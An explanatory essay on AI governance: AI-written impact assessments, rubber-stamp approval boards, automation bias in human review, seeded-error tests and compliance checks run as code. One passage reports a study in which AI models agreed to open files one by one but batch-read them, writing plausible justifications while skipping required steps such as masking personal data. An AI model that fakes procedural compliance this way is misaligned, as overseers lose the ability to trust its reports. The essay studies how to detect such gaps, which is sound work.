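Employees who fill in impact assessments have a deadline, and often their reviewer mainly checks that every box contains text. They can satisfy that reviewer by reusing last year's answers or by having a language model write new ones. Readers caught the repeated passages in New York's bias audits and in Delve's leaked drafts because the wording was identical. A language model can describe two systems that nobody examined without repeating a sentence, so comparing documents will catch fewer of these cases in future.

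Companies are spending more on AI for compliance work although many doubt its accuracy (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain*). Teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to Hodge's later article, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (2026). The missing checks may not have caused the fines, because careless companies probably skip checks and also break rules in other ways.

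AI models can also report work they haven't done. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told six models to check 50 files by opening each one individually. In 60 sessions with no added pressure or warning, none of the models followed the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions, then read the files in a batch each time.

Two of Shin's other tasks resemble compliance work more closely. When required to, the models recorded a reason for each decision in 97 percent of sessions, but found and masked personal data before analyzing a file in only 4 percent. The models reliably produced the part that a reader would see. Shin attributes this to training that rewards models for text that people like, regardless of what the models did to produce it. The results fit that explanation, but the study didn't compare models trained in different ways from the start.

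Nine people who read only the models' text failed, as a group, to recognize any of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed the procedure. A program that read the log of the models' actions classified at least 95 percent of sessions correctly. Shin also offers a proof that nobody can reliably detect the gap from text alone. An auditor who can do more than read the text could still learn something by hiding an error in one of the files and seeing whether the model reports it.

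All six models are at least a year old, and companies now use much stronger ones. The behavior was also easy to change. An explicit ban on batch reading raised compliance to 90 percent or more in four of the six, and a single correction fixed the behavior in all 30 sessions where Shin tried one. A company that uses AI for compliance work should therefore state which shortcuts it forbids and keep the action logs, which also let it check whether newer models behave better.

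AI can both write and check records, but to check them it needs access to the underlying evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI-written drafts with planted errors. The model could look up lines in companies' financial statements, one at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. An AI reviewer that sees only a completed questionnaire is in the same position as the model with no lookups.

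Omissions are even harder to detect. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. In a risk assessment, the most dangerous error may well be a hazard that nobody mentions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so some systems may have found more errors partly because they objected to more things.

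Inside a company, signs that an assessment was copied or written by AI include a long document finished in ten minutes or a description of a feature the system doesn't have. But an AI-written assessment can be more accurate than a careless one written by a person. A fair test would use systems whose hazards engineers already know. If copied and AI-written assessments listed as many of those hazards as assessments by people who had tested the systems, the shortcuts would be harmless and this prediction would not matter much.

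### Approval boards that almost never refuse

A board usually reviews a project after it has a budget, a sponsor and sometimes a signed contract. Members who refuse it have to justify themselves to colleagues whose help they will need later, and they can avoid that conflict by approving it with conditions. Interviews and theory suggest that many boards lack the authority to refuse projects. This evidence can't show how often boards do refuse, and companies seldom publish that figure.

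A low refusal rate alone would prove nothing. Suppose employees at each of two companies come up with 100 proposals, 30 of which are too weak to approve.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals that managers drop before the meeting | 28 | 0 |
| Proposals that reach the board | 72 | 100 |
| Refusals, all of weak proposals | 2 | 3 |
| Refusal rate | 2.8% | 3% |
| Weak proposals that the board approves | 0 | 27 |

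Company B's board is close to useless, yet it refuses a slightly larger share of proposals than Company A's. Company A's board may be so strict that managers don't bother to submit weak proposals. EY's survey found that companies sometimes bypass governance altogether, so some of the worst proposals may never reach a board.

A high refusal rate isn't proof of good review. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human checkpoints make AI-assisted social science reliable, based on 280 runs that three experts assessed without knowing which procedure produced each one. It counts a run as a failure if the approved work has a critical defect, and as a success if the human in charge refuses to approve flawed work. This is a sensible way to measure whether bad work gets out, but someone who refused every run would never fail by this standard. A company would therefore also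 need to count the good proposals that its review board blocks.

The drafts and minutes from before the vote are more informative than the vote. They may show that a team narrowed a project, added a test or dropped the project after the board's staff asked questions. If a board has met for two years without any such change, and most contracts were signed before its meetings, it probably has little influence. The company could also submit a few invented proposals with disqualifying defects and tell only the chair which ones they are. A board that stopped nearly all of them would refute the prediction in substance, even if it refused almost no real proposals.

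### Reviewers who sign without objecting

AI increases the number of decisions people have to review, and most of its output looks fine, so reviewers have little reason to slow down. Suppose the freight company's ranker proposes 2,000 rejections a month. A recruiter would need 100 hours to spend three minutes on each, but just over two hours to spend four seconds on each. If the recruiter's manager has set aside only five hours a month, the manager has limited the review to nine seconds per rejection.

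Green's article is the best-known critique of relying on such reviews. Green compared 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, more than half of which were laws or bills, with research on how people use algorithms. London police officers, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. When judges overruled risk scores, they frequently did so to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, so frequent overrides don't prove that oversight is good. Green found some contrary evidence, including child welfare staff who caught many of a screening tool's errors, but concluded that oversight rules mostly create a false sense of security and shift blame to front-line employees.

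Most of that research predates today's language models, but newer experiments have tested the kind of hiring decision the freight company makes. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose applicants to interview, with four minutes for each set of five résumés. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favored one group, they favored the same group in up to 90 percent of cases. The résumés were similar in quality, so the experiment shows how readily people follow biased advice when choosing between comparable candidates, but not whether they would reject advice to pick an obviously worse one.

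Professionals did no better in a larger experiment by the European Commission's research center. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, with a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They followed it as often as others followed an AI that ignored those characteristics. Participants earned more if the person they chose performed well, so like hiring managers, they had a reason to follow any advice they thought accurate. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

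Reviewers may also accept more AI errors when rejecting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people skeptical of AI caught more errors. Many companies require a written explanation for overruling an AI and only a click for agreeing with it, which may discourage objections in the same way.

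Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced. Training people to use AI may not prevent these errors either. In a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, some physicians received AI advice that contained errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians given error-free advice had a diagnostic accuracy of 84.9 percent, and those given flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower.

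There is also good evidence that AI can improve human review. Courts issue default judgments when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked whether such cases met the legal requirements were faster and more accurate with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because reviewers can become more accurate without catching any of the AI's errors. For example, a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time alone can reach 95 percent by always agreeing with an AI that is right 95 percent of the time. That may satisfy a company that uses AI to help reviewers, but it shouldn't satisfy one that relies on reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes.

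*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial tasks. An employee who knows the applicants and the job might do better than a volunteer with four minutes, but working conditions could also make the employee do worse. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), overseers need three things: knowledge that they may overrule the system, no career penalty for doing so, and practice on cases where the system is known to be wrong. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly doesn't meet the second condition, even if company policy gives the recruiter authority to overrule the system.

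### A seeded test of human review

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing and effectiveness need direct testing. A company can do this with seeded errors, a known number of defects that it plants in the review queue.

Suppose the freight company adds 20 invented applications to the 2,000 rejections that its recruiters review in a month. Each invented résumé lists the required license, but the ranker's record gives "no license" as the reason for rejection. The test is harmless because no real applicant depends on the outcome. The recruiters complete all 20 review forms and object to eight of the rejections.

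*catch rate = 8 ÷ 20 = 40 percent*

Because the test had only 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 19 to 64 percent. A test with 100 planted errors and 40 catches would narrow it to about 30 to 50 percent. Even at the top of the wider range, recruiters would miss more than a third of such errors, yet an auditor who looked only at the forms would have found perfect compliance.

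The company also has to count objections to sound decisions, because a recruiter who objected to everything would catch all 20 planted errors. The result applies only to the kind of error the company planted, and recruiters who catch a missing license may still miss a biased ranking. Recruiters should know that these tests happen and that nobody will punish them for a miss, but not when the tests will take place. Planted errors should be rare, since people tend to look harder when they keep finding mistakes.

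A second round could help explain the misses. If recruiters with half the usual queue caught 15 of another 20 errors, lack of time would be the likely cause, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20. The company should also check what happened to the eight objections from the first round. If managers overruled six of them, the review stopped only two of the 20 bad rejections, and giving recruiters more time would not solve the problem.

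Catch rates above 90 percent at several companies would be strong evidence against the prediction, provided that workloads were ordinary and managers acted on the objections.

### Corrective actions that change the document

Suppose the auditor now reports that recruiters missed 12 of the 20 errors. The governance team can rewrite the instructions, remind recruiters to read carefully and have them sign the new version. This takes a week and gives the auditor something to inspect. Shortening the queue or showing the résumé beside the score would probably help more, but would require money from the recruiting department or a change from the vendor. If managers judge the team by how quickly it closes findings, it will choose the new instructions.

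The main evidence is *Audit masquerade*, which found that most corrective actions after safety audits addressed paperwork. Comparable figures for AI audits don't seem to exist. The same causes could plausibly produce this pattern in AI companies, but changing software is cheaper than rebuilding a factory, so the share of real fixes might be higher.

An employee can check this prediction by reading the evidence attached to the last 50 closed findings, leaving out any that really are about documents. A new version number for a policy suggests a change to the document, while an entry in the software's change log or a smaller review queue suggests a change to the system or its use. The prediction would be wrong if, at most companies in a reasonable sample, more than half of the remaining findings led to a change in the system or its use and a repeat test found fewer errors.

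### Checks that run as code

The main attraction of "governance as code" is that a company can't make a failing software test pass by revising a policy. Paul and Nandy turned the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act into 43 automated checks that run before release, at release and while the system is in use. Each check either passes or fails, and records the result under the article of the Act it relates to.

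One of the checks would catch the failure in the hypothetical example of a chatbot whose document collection was rebuilt. It compares the collection's digital fingerprint with the one from the last assessment. If they differ, it requires a new assessment, and editing the old one is not enough. On a real company's advisory chatbot, the check caught the first of three rebuilds in six weeks, during which the rate of fabricated answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent.

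The 43 checks found the same eight problems as a manual audit of the chatbot, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours examining the failures the checks flagged, so the savings came mostly from spending less time collecting evidence. But Paul and Nandy tested only two systems, using their own interpretation of the law. The comparison with the manual audit also can't detect problems that both methods missed.

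Vague requirements still need a number. For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate the pass mark as follows:

*pass mark = the higher of (minimum standard) and (performance the provider claims − decline it tolerates)*

If the minimum is 90 percent and the provider claims 97 and tolerates a decline of 3 points, the pass mark is 94. If the provider claims only 92, subtracting 3 gives 89, so the minimum of 90 applies. A provider can lower its own pass mark as far as the minimum by claiming less, so someone with no stake in the product should set the minimum. The program saves all three numbers with their sources, which makes the choice visible.

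Code can't fix most of the earlier steps. Paul and Nandy's checks assume that someone has already classified the system correctly, and a system missing from the inventory may never go through them. The checks also find only what their designers thought to measure. In the second system, which wrote marketing text, a safety filter blocked 99.2 percent of openly harmful output but let through 34 percent of misleading claims that were technically true. If the company had tested only for openly harmful output, it would have rated the filter as excellent and missed the misleading claims.

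For human review, code can confirm that someone approved a decision and compare the length of the queue with the number of reviewers, but it can't show whether the reviewer read the résumé. The company would still need to seed errors and check whether reviewers catch them. Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence" in a passing result. An engineer can also lower a pass mark the night before a release. The change history, unlike most questionnaires, will normally record who did it, but someone with the authority to stop the release has to read that history.
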